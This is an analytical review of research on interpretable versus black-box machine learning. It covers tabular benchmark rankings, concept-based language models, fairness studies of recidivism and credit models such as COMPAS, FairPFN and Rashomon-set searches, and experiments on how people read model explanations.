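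Cheng and colleagues raised their model's regression rating by 228 Elo points by improving only the simulated processes, with changes that included a richer set of functions and more realistic category frequencies. The benefit for classifiers seems smaller. On another benchmark, all their changes together, including some to the network itself, added 127 points for regression and 43 for classification.

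Elo ratings come from counting which of two methods has the lower error on each data set. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win about ten times out of eleven. Since this doesn't show by how much it wins, benchmarks also report "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for each data set as

(error of the method − error of the best method) / error of the method

A method with an error of 0.20 has an improvability of 20% if the best method's error is 0.16. The table gives results from Cheng and colleagues for the 98 classification data sets in BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later periods and on new groups. The foundation models ran with default settings. For each of the other methods, the table shows the tuned version that combines several fitted models.

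| Method | Type | Elo | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,405 | 9.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,377 | 13.3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,206 | 19.7% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,169 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,143 | 21.6% |
| Random forest | Many trees | 962 | 27.6% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 949 | 31.0% |

The linear model's rating is close to that of the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction. But when the linear model loses, it tends to lose by more than the random forest does. Both are far behind the foundation models.

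BeyondArena's list contains no GAMs. TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, has included the explainable boosting machine, a GAM built from boosted trees. But none of the top 39 of the 99 entries in Cheng and colleagues' TabArena ranking for autumn 2026 is a GAM. Kumo-Tabular leads with an Elo of 1,957, and the 39th entry has about 1,338. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, a GAM below 39th place would lose to Kumo-Tabular on at least 97% of data sets.

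In the first results from *TabArena* (2025), tuned neural networks and boosted trees were at the top, and LightGBM's improvability was 8.3%. By autumn 2026 it had risen to 17.1%, mainly because LightGBM was being compared with better models. Some of the increase may be due to chance, since the best of 99 results on each data set will usually be better than the best of a shorter list.

### Is the lead large enough to matter?

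We can use improvability to estimate how much better a foundation model would be in practice. If the best method's error on a typical BeyondArena task is 1, CatBoost's is 1 / (1 − 0.206) = 1.26 and Kumo-Tabular's is 1 / (1 − 0.097) = 1.11, about 12% lower than CatBoost's. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over many data sets as if they came from one. If error means 1 − AUC, as it does on TabArena for tasks with two categories, a 12% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85.

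Results from AIMultiple, an industry analyst's website, are similar. On its medium-sized data sets with mixed input types, the foundation model LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 85.5%, compared with 83.4% for CatBoost. AIMultiple is a weaker source than the benchmarks, but its estimate agrees well with theirs. In lending, a difference of this size would mean that the foundation model correctly ranks about 21 more out of 1,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one good payer than CatBoost does.

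This difference would probably matter to a large lender, because a small improvement in ranking can prevent many defaults over a million loans. Semenova and colleagues might consider it negligible, since they treated models within five percentage points of error as equally good. The benefit also depends on where the improvement occurs, because AUC counts every pair of borrowers equally, while a bank mostly cares about applicants near its cut-off. Hoadley made a similar complaint about fraud detection, where staff can check only a small share of transactions. His clients wanted to save money, and the score with the fewest errors overall might not save the most.

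These results weaken the claim that there is no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The 2026 rankings are strong evidence against the idea that a readable model can usually match the best available model on public data sets that nobody has specially prepared. Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems – because they can't". This looks too strong as a general statement about tabular data, because neural networks now lead the broad rankings for it.

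A weaker claim still holds, that good readable models come close to flexible ones on many tabular problems. The rankings don't show how models compare on the noisy problems Rudin has in mind, where chance hides the differences between them, because BeyondArena groups its data sets by features such as size, number of inputs and type of split, but not by noise. A direct test would compare a carefully built GAM with a foundation model on lending or medical records, with experts preparing the inputs for both.

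Rudin's stronger proposed rule, which forbids a black box when a readable model does equally well, would apply less often if foundation models remained even slightly more accurate. Her weaker rule would become more useful, because it would require a bank to publish the size of the difference. Foundation models might also help people build better readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which interactions a GAM should include. The bank would then use what the foundation model learned from simulated processes to build the GAM, and give applicants only the GAM.

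### What average rankings hide

A method's average performance on 51 data sets may be a poor guide to how well it will do on one bank's records. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the rankings can be by adding two imaginary methods to TabArena. One came sixth on every data set and ranked first by Elo. The other came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, but it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. These rankings reward methods that avoid bad results, which may not be the ones that do best on a particular bank's loans.

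Tschalzev and colleagues then looked at each data set separately, using repeated splits of the data to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. On nine of the 51 data sets, none of the newer models improved on the older methods. The older methods included a linear model, simple neural networks and several kinds of trees, so the best of them was not necessarily readable. Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable, meaning that each was the only one to reach the best performance on at least one data set. The explainable boosting machine is not among the irreplaceable models they name. This matters less for Rudin's argument, which only requires a readable model to match the best one.

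On BeyondArena's classification data sets, the linear model's average place was about 29th of 41, roughly the same as the random forest's. But on an average that gives extra weight to high places, the linear model scored 16.6 and the random forest 22.0, where lower is better. The linear model must therefore do very well on some data sets and very badly on others. A bank should test a simple model on its own records before deciding it needs a complicated one.

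Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison. Tschalzev and colleagues found that every model they checked did better on most data sets after tuning or after combining several versions, so a fair test has to tune the older methods too. Rudin likewise objects to comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and concluding that readable models are inaccurate. In the BeyondArena table, the boosted trees and linear models were tuned but the foundation models were not, so unequal tuning can't explain the foundation models' lead.

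### Gains from repairing the data

These benchmarks all use fixed data sets, so they don't measure the gains from correcting the data. Rudin saw such gains in her work on New York's power grid, where her team wanted to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' notes and from cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. She reports that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on fixed data. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. The most accurate models the team found were sparse.

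However, the project had no comparison group, such as a second team that worked on the same records with a black box and its explanations. A team could also use a readable model to find faults in the data and then train a black box on the corrected records, and the black box might gain just as much from the corrections. Rudin's experience is a good reason to build a readable model first, but it doesn't show that the readable model should also make the final predictions.

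Researchers can also favour their own methods. Besides uneven tuning, Rudin suspects that some researchers prepared the data differently for certain methods or repeated their experiments until they got the result they wanted. Hoadley admits that people in industry and universities sometimes look at the test data while adjusting a model. Many of the results above, including those for TabAbax and the GAM of Dimitriadis and colleagues, come from people testing their own models. Independent rankings with shared rules reduce this problem, although designers can still adjust their models to a public benchmark over time.

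### Interpretable networks for images

There is less evidence for interpretable models on images. Photographs and scans have no ready-made inputs such as income or debt, and their labels contain little of the noise that makes models perform alike. Rudin argues that image models can have some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her team's simplified model for mammograms suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small.

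Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that a network's explanations are right. Rudin's networks compare parts of an image with stored examples, or prototypes, but a viewer may not know which similarity led the network to match two parts. A network might match two shadows on chest X-rays because of faint marks that one type of machine leaves on its images. Its accuracy would stay high on other images from the same hospital, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake.

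Concept bottleneck models try to avoid this by having people name the features in advance. The network first estimates how strongly an image shows each concept, such as "jagged edge" or "dense tissue" in a mammogram. In the original design, it then predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of these estimates. A doctor can check whether the edge is jagged. But someone has to label the concepts in the training images, and a fixed list will leave out some of what matters. Later versions therefore add a channel for information that no named concept covers.

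### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied this idea to text. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Since no suitable list of concepts existed, they collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label passages with these concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

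Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary kind of network. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits the network's output into parts. The score for each possible word is then

sum over concepts of (strength of the concept × its effect on that word) + remainder

The remainder covers whatever the named concepts miss. Because the sum is exact, a reader can see how much each concept contributed to a word, and can remove a concept's influence by setting its strength to zero. The last step therefore resembles a scorecard with 33,000 entries. The concepts are things people can recognise in a text and were not derived from a theory of how people write, so the design restricts the model more to help the reader than to match the data-generating process.

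Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size trained with about 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its average performance on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of theirs. This comparison can't show how much interpretability itself lowers performance, because a model with less training should do worse anyway, and the other models also differed in their training data and design.

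In their other experiment, a more direct test of the question, they trained models with and without the concept module, using amounts of computing power that ranged over a factor of about a thousand. They did this both for models that predict the next word and for models that, like Steerling-8B, learn to fill in hidden words. The module reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up less than 1% of the largest models.

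This is good evidence that designers can add a readable last step to a language model with little loss of accuracy, at least up to the sizes tested. It also partly answers Rudin's remark that nobody knows what "interpretable" would mean for such models. But the last step shows only which concepts led to a word, not how the rest of the network detected those concepts. Similarly, a loan applicant might learn that the bank refused her because the model rated her "financially unstable", without being able to see how the model produced that rating.

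## Experiments on fairness with real and simulated data

The best-known test case for interpretable and fair classifiers is a set of court records from Broward County, Florida. It covers people whom the county scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014, and includes any new charges they faced later. ProPublica compiled the data and used them to argue that COMPAS was racially biased. Researchers have since used them to compare COMPAS with interpretable models.

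### The three-rule model

The rule list that the CORELS algorithm found for Broward County predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

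Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates on the Broward data. The list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

Anyone can check the list for unfairness. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Less obviously, it predicts that a woman with two prior offences will not be arrested if she is 20 but will be if she is 21, although the risk of reoffending generally falls with age. A monotonicity constraint on age would rule this out. A defence lawyer could find both problems in a few minutes, but nobody outside the company that owns COMPAS can check its formula for similar faults.

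### The dispute over ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica supported its accusation with two analyses. It compared error rates and found that black defendants who did not reoffend had received high scores more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. It also ran a regression that predicted the COMPAS score from race, age, criminal history and other facts. Race had a large coefficient, which ProPublica took as evidence that COMPAS gives black defendants higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record.

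Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that the regression was wrong to assume a linear effect of age. According to the company's documentation, the raw score is a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people with no earlier record, and these scores should lie on a straight line. In the data, they instead fall by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that.

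If COMPAS scores depend nonlinearly on age, a linear model will overestimate them at some ages and underestimate them at others. Since race and age are correlated in the Broward data, race can then help correct these errors and get a nonzero coefficient even if COMPAS doesn't use it. To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the nonlinear age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from age and criminal history, with and without race. Boosted trees had a root mean squared error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race among people of the same age and criminal history.

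This small improvement in accuracy doesn't rule out a gap that matters, however. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by a constant 0.24 points. Knowing someone's group then lowers the squared error by

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.24² ≈ 0.014

which is also the difference between 0.520² and 0.506². For a defendant under 33, 0.24 points is as much as being four years younger adds to the score. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the answers about work and education, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction. They have shown that ProPublica's regression can't establish that COMPAS depends on race, but not that it doesn't.

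Rudin and colleagues answer ProPublica's error-rate analysis by reporting that a model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal error rates do not prove that a score uses race. Unequal error rates still matter to a defendant who would not have reoffended but stays in jail because of a high score. The disagreement is partly about which measure to use, because calibration conflicts with equal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. Rudin and colleagues would put transparency first, and the dispute over age and race supports their view, since a published formula would have settled it.

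### From Florida to Kentucky

A single county is a narrow basis for general claims, and the Broward analysis included only 1,954 people, too few to reveal small differences. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, added nine years of court records from the whole state of Kentucky. They predicted six outcomes (any new offence, and violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour offences) over six months and over two years. Black boxes did not perform significantly better than readable models on any of these 12 tasks. The readable models also generally outperformed COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published points score that courts in several states use.

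Models trained on data from Broward County tended to do worse in Kentucky, and vice versa. In Broward County, 45.5% of people had any new charge within two years. The Kentucky figure was 20.4%, but it counts only charges that led to a conviction. Wang and colleagues accept that this difference in labels may explain some of the loss in accuracy. They advise courts to build models from local data and update them regularly. A short, readable rule partly reflects the police and courts that produced its labels, even if it looks like a general truth about offenders.

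The fairness experiments tested two interpretable models that predict two-year reoffending in Kentucky: a whole-number score from RiskSLIM and an explainable boosting machine. Both were approximately calibrated for black and white defendants and for men and women, and both ranked people about equally well within each group. The Arnold score failed the calibration test at high values. Results for people of other races were less consistent, and the coarse racial categories made them hard to interpret.

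Wang and colleagues left out equal error rates because these apply to yes-or-no decisions, not scores. But once a judge uses a cut-off to decide whom to release, those decisions have error rates, and calibration does not make them equal.

### Why arrests are a biased label

A test of calibration also assumes that the label is right. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested or charged. Wang and colleagues used convictions in Kentucky partly because a model trained on all charges might predict who gets arrested, which depends on how the police work.

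Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40% of released defendants commit another crime within two years. The police catch half of these people in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 10%, although the true rates are equal. A model that predicts 20% and 10% is perfectly calibrated against arrests.

The difference in policing also affects the inputs. If the police record offences at the same rates as they catch reoffenders, someone who has committed eight past offences has about four on record in the first neighbourhood and two in the second. The third rule of the Broward list then predicts arrest for the first person, while the second person, if over 23, meets none of the three rules. A defendant can follow every step of the list without learning that the police record offences more thoroughly in one neighbourhood. Using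 convictions instead of arrests removes the arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it doesn't add the crimes that the police missed.

### Writing the bias into the model

If a bank or court knows how its labels became biased, it can include this process in the training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do this with short logical programs. A neural network predicts the fair label, which nobody recorded, and the program describes how bias turned it into the recorded one. For a loan, let p be the network's estimate of the chance that an applicant deserves approval. Let n be the chance that bias turns a deserved approval into a refusal, and m the chance that it turns a deserved refusal into an approval. Then

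P(recorded approval) = p × (1 − n) + (1 − p) × m

Training adjusts the network until the left-hand side matches the bank's files. Suppose that 80% of a group of similar applicants deserve approval, n is 30% and m is zero. The files then show that the bank approved 56% of them. An ordinary classifier learns 56%, but the network learns 80%, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which matches the files.

Adriaensen and colleagues provide templates for three kinds of bias:

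- **Label bias:** the inputs are correct but the recorded decisions are not, as in the loan example.
- **Measurement bias:** an input is a poor stand-in for what matters. For example, days worked in the past three years understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.
- **Historical bias:** discrimination has changed people's real circumstances, for example by lowering their incomes, so that they actually default more often.

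When an input is mismeasured, the program averages the network's predictions over the possible true values, weighting each prediction by how likely that true value is given the recorded value and the person's group.

In simulations with known bias, the method nearly matched a network trained on the fair labels in both accuracy and the gap between groups. The other fairness methods generally closed the gap but were less accurate on the fair labels. When the groups truly differed, the other methods removed this difference, while the logical program kept it.

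The most useful test used real people's prejudice. In an earlier study, researchers primed annotators to be biased against boys, then had them guess from the files of 856 students whether each would pass an exam. The actual exam results served as fair labels. Adriaensen and colleagues trained their model on the annotators' guesses, assuming the rate of bias was known, and it predicted the exam results better than the competing methods did. But when they scored all the methods against the biased guesses, the competing methods looked better. This is the same reversal as in the example of the clerks' interest rates, but with real human judgments.

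### When the assumed bias is wrong

The loan example shows that the results depend heavily on the assumed rate of bias. In the files, 56% of applications are approved, and the true rate of unfair refusals is 30%.

| Assumed rate of unfair refusals | Estimated share who deserve approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 40% | 93% |

All four rows fit the bank's files perfectly, so a method can't learn the rate of bias from those files. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier is uniquely best if training has to find both the classifier and the rate. They would set the rate from background knowledge, or estimate it from a small sample with both fair and biased labels. Such a sample exists for exams. For crime, someone would have to find out about offences the police never recorded.

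The paper's experiment on this problem varied the assumed rate from 0% to 100% while the true rate was 30%. The classifier was most accurate at the correct rate. Small errors in the assumed rate did little harm, but large ones reduced accuracy and moved the gap between groups away from its true value. The experiment varied only the rate, so it doesn't show what happens when a bank mistakes one kind of bias for another, which could matter more in practice. For example, a bank that mistook real differences in income for prejudice in its files would lend to people who can't repay.

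More detailed programs did not always work better. On the student data, a program that allowed no bias in a student's favour beat the full version, perhaps because only 149 students had failed, too few to give a good estimate of how often annotators wrongly passed someone.

### Learning from simulated discrimination

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to avoid specifying the bias at all. They trained a tabular foundation model, the type that now leads the accuracy rankings, on about 1.5 million simulated processes that contain discrimination. In each process, a protected attribute with two values influences other variables and the outcome. A program generates a biased table, then removes all effects of the protected attribute and calculates what the outcomes would have been. The model is trained to predict these fair outcomes from the biased table. A user then gives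 it a real table and names the protected attribute.

On 40% of the 600 simulated data sets, no competing method was both more accurate than the network and less affected by the protected attribute, although some of these methods had access to the true causal process. On two real data sets, about law students and census incomes, the average causal effect of race on the network's predictions was below 0.01, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary model.

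Some individual effects are larger than the averages. On the law-school data, changing a person's race always altered the prediction by less than 0.05. On the census data, the largest change is below 0.2 according to the main text but 0.75 according to an appendix. These measurements depend on causal diagrams that Robertson and colleagues assumed for the two data sets. As with Kusner and colleagues' law students, there are no fair outcomes to test the predictions against.

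When the assumptions fail, the model becomes an ordinary classifier. Its predictions are then as biased as before, and the user gets no error message. In simulations, this happened when something else influenced the protected attribute and when there was more than one protected attribute. On the law-school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions depend more on sex. With fewer than 250 records, the model sometimes left or created effects of up to 0.2, and where discrimination was severe it tended to overcorrect.

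Both methods use knowledge of the data-generating process to improve fairness, but neither produces a fully readable classifier. With the logical programs, an applicant can read and dispute the bank's assumption that 30% of refusals were unfair, but she can't read the network that assesses her. With FairPFN, she can read neither the assumptions nor the network. The first method could easily be made readable by replacing its network with logistic regression, which is itself a very small neural network. Robertson and colleagues suggest that FairPFN could produce corrected versions of the inputs, which a bank could then use to train any model it prefers.

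### Searching for fairness among accurate models

A bank could instead look for a fair model among those that predict the records about equally well. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such a search can achieve. It counts any assignment of yes-or-no decisions to the people in a data set as a model, whether or not a learning method could produce it. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying, the most accurate decision is to approve her. Refusing her raises the chance of a mistake from 48% to 52%, which adds only 0.04 expected mistakes. With 1,000 applicants, giving up half a percentage point of accuracy allows five extra expected mistakes, enough to change 125 such decisions.

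Their method equalises approval rates by refusing borderline applicants from the favoured group and approving borderline applicants from the other, starting with the least certain cases. On German credit records and American health records, this removed the whole gap and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On census incomes, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

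Models picked at random from the same set were far less fair. With a tolerance of two points on the German data, choosing the fairest of about 40 random models would reduce the gap by 46%. A lender that considers only accuracy is therefore unlikely to end up with one of the fairest models.

Dai and colleagues also show that the number of acceptable models grows roughly as B^N, where N is the number of people and B rises from 1 towards 2 as the tolerance increases. A data set of 1,000 people has about 10^41 acceptable models if B is 1.1, and about 10^79 if B is 1.2. They advise companies to search with the largest tolerance they can accept, but warn that in large data sets a typical model is close to that limit.

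The search also determines who gets a different decision. Removing the gap in the German data changed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. There were fewer women, so each change moved their average further. All the changes for women were from unfavourable to favourable predictions, and all those for men were the reverse. A man on the borderline could reasonably ask why he was now refused a loan.

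These results set an upper limit on what a bank could achieve, because a real classifier has to use a rule that also works for new applicants, and the method uses each person's group directly to choose decisions, which the law may forbid. The method also takes its probabilities from the recorded outcomes, so it doesn't correct label bias.

### How short scorecards narrow the choice

Readable models leave less room for such a search. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade and colleagues used an exact solver to find how large a gap a readable model of a given length and accuracy can have in each direction. They studied whole-number scorecards and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. They set the tolerance as a share of the difference between the best model's error and the error of always predicting the more common outcome. If these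 errors are 15% and 25%, a tolerance of 10% allows errors up to 16%.

The table shows their results for credit-card defaults in Taiwan at that tolerance, averaged over five samples of 500 people. The gap is the share of men the model predicts will default minus the same share for women, in percentage points.

| Model class | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, at most 15 non-zero numbers | −21.5 | 12.0 |
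| Scorecard, at most 9 non-zero numbers | −12.4 | −0.9 |
| Decision diagram, at most 7 questions | −31.0 | 22.9 |
| Decision diagram, at most 4 questions | −29.2 | 20.2 |

A lender can find accurate scorecards with 15 numbers that favour either sex. Among those with nine numbers, even the scorecard most favourable to women predicts default slightly more often for women than for men, on average across the five samples. Langlade and colleagues overstate this result when they call the disadvantage "certifiably inevitable". Because the average gap is small and its standard deviation across the samples is 10.8 points, the most favourable scorecard must have favoured women in at least one sample.

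The pattern was stronger in the Broward data. With a tolerance of 20% and only five non-zero numbers, every acceptable scorecard predicted reoffending more often for African-American defendants than for others, by at least 18.7 points on average. In the census data, scorecards with fewer than 20 non-zero numbers always predicted high incomes more often for men. But some of these scorecards correctly identified high-income women more often than high-income men, so how much limiting the non-zero numbers reduces fairness depends on how fairness is measured.

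Each question in the decision diagrams can be a weighted sum of many inputs, so the diagrams avoid the problem in the table but are much harder to read. A lender that wants short rules and equal rates may therefore have to accept lower accuracy. The solver computes the exact trade-off for the lender's training records, but the gaps in rates may differ for new applicants.

Readability still helps people notice unfair treatment. One scorecard in the study adds 5 points for each of two particular months in which a payment was late, adds 2 points for being female, and predicts default when the total exceeds 10. If a man and a woman were both late in those two months and have no other points, the card predicts that he will repay and that she will default. Anyone who reads the card can see this and ask for the 2 points to be removed.

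### Who gets the readable model

Some systems use a readable model only for the people it handles well and send everyone else to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether groups have equal access to the readable model. An example system trained on the Broward data has three rules. Two predict that people aged 30 or over will not reoffend, one for those with no prior crimes and the other for those with one to three. The third predicts that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes will reoffend. A random forest decides every other case, including everyone under 24. Because only one rule predicts reoffending, many of the people with a reason to contest their prediction have no rule to contest.

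Across four training methods and three data sets, Jabbar Zare and colleagues found large differences in how often the readable part of the model handled cases from different age, sex or racial groups. In some models it handled nearly all cases from one group and almost none from another. The differences were typically largest when the readable part handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method, it generally handled African-American defendants in Broward County less often than other defendants.

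They then added a constraint during training that limited the difference between groups to five percentage points. The differences on new cases fell sharply, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. The models often became fairer by other measures too. With one method, for example, tightening the limit for men and women from 25 points to 5 reduced the gap in true positive rates from about 25 points to 18 when the readable part handled more than three quarters of the Broward cases. But the constraint did not make the assignment of individuals less arbitrary, since two models of nearly equal accuracy could still send the same person to different parts.

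This result also qualifies Wang and colleagues' remark that existing ways of enforcing fairness generally don't suit readable models, because they make them unreadable. Constraining which rule lists the search may return leaves the rules as readable as before.

### A credit study with a doubtful baseline

A comparison from a Southern European online lender suggests that simpler models may also treat groups more equally. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 loan applications, 15.2% of which ended in default. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions was 67% of the other group's. A neural network had a higher AUC (0.792) but a lower ratio (0.58). Adversarial debiasing, a fairness method, did better than plain logistic regression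 on both measures, with an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84.

One of the reported figures casts doubt on the comparison. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Alcarva reports 0.162 for logistic regression. Someone who predicted a 15.2% chance of default for every applicant would score

0.152 × 0.848 ≈ 0.129

which is better than the fitted model. The logistic regression may have given defaults extra weight in training, or the test sample may have contained more defaulters than the full data. Either could distort its probabilities or the test and, with a fixed cut-off for approval, change the share of each group that gets a loan. The difference between 0.67 and 0.58 may therefore come partly from how Alcarva set up the models and not from how complex they are.

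## Experiments with people who use the models

A readable model helps a loan officer only if she reads it correctly and makes better decisions as a result. Researchers have tested this mostly on paid online participants, who had nothing to lose from a bad decision, but they have also run randomised trials in courts.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants either saw its formula and weights or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models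 made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Both groups would have made more accurate estimates, on average, if they had copied the model.

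The last two apartments were unusual, with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms in the three-bathroom apartment add $700,000, almost as much as its floor area (726 square feet at $1,000 each). The model has no interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms, which makes its prediction far too high here. For this apartment, people who saw the formula corrected the mistake less than people with a black box did. A repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

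This counts against Rudin's claim that people who can read a model will adjust for what it leaves out. Anyone who saw the two-input formula could tell that it ignored the number of bedrooms, which was on the same screen.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the formula did make them worse again, but this effect essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank could ask loan officers to record their own view first, or flag unusual applicants.

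The length of the formula also mattered. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating ordinary prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned. They also used only one kind of model on one task. Even their black boxes were linear formulas, so the experiments measure the effect of showing people a simple model rather than the effect of replacing a complicated one.

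### Readable models for schools and tax offices

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared different kinds of models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate, again online. The education model predicted which students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The housing model predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

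Each participant used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house and then named the input that affected the model's outputs most overall. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. In the education study, participants' predictions were most accurate for the black box without explanations. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing. With the decision tree, they often named the input at the top of the tree as the most important, even when it wasn't.

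The results show that a tree diagram can mislead people who work in the field, but the tasks were not a hard test of black boxes. A teacher who doesn't understand the model may still guess correctly that a student who has failed before will fail again. All participants also saw how important each input was overall, which revealed much of the answer to the second task. Bell and colleagues admit that this task confused some people, because it showed them a single case but asked about the whole model. With about 160 answers per group, the experiments could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points. Neither task required anyone to find a fault in the model, though finding faults is one of Rudin's main reasons for wanting readable models.

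### Noticing discrimination

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model as simple and unfair as they could make it. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its predictions were correct for 93.7% of candidates, slightly below the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

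In an online experiment, 83 people judged eight candidates with the model's help. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy figures, and the third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates. The information was true, but none of it revealed the model's rule, and nobody worked out the full rule. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in each of the other two groups.

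The model was a single if-then rule, which is an interpretable form, but no group in the experiment saw it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of irrelevant information, not the effect of a readable model. Most people would probably have objected to the rule if they had read it.

Relevant information had the opposite effect in Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, whose studies showed 818 non-experts post-hoc explanations of biased loan models in several visual styles. Clearer displays helped people understand the model, and they then perceived more bias and trusted it less. Displays that stated the effect of each input explicitly also helped people detect bias more accurately, though the improvement was small (0.22 standard deviations). However, redesigning the display so that people noticed less bias raised their trust, even though the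 model was just as biased. A lender that chooses its own display could raise trust in the same way.

People can also look for discrimination by comparing a model's results across groups, without reading the model. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of audit with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. A dashboard used four measures of fairness to show how a job-matching algorithm treated different groups. The researchers used simulated data, so they knew which biases it contained.

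Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age, and tried to name the group that the algorithm treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. People who spent longer on the tasks succeeded more often, but those who scored higher on a test of the fairness measures did not. How well people thought they understood the tool depended more on whether they were familiar with such measures than on their test scores.

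Verheyden and colleagues also asked participants what might have contributed to the bias. To answer, only ten people used the dashboard's diagram of how the inputs were related. An audit may therefore show that a group does badly without helping anyone find out why.

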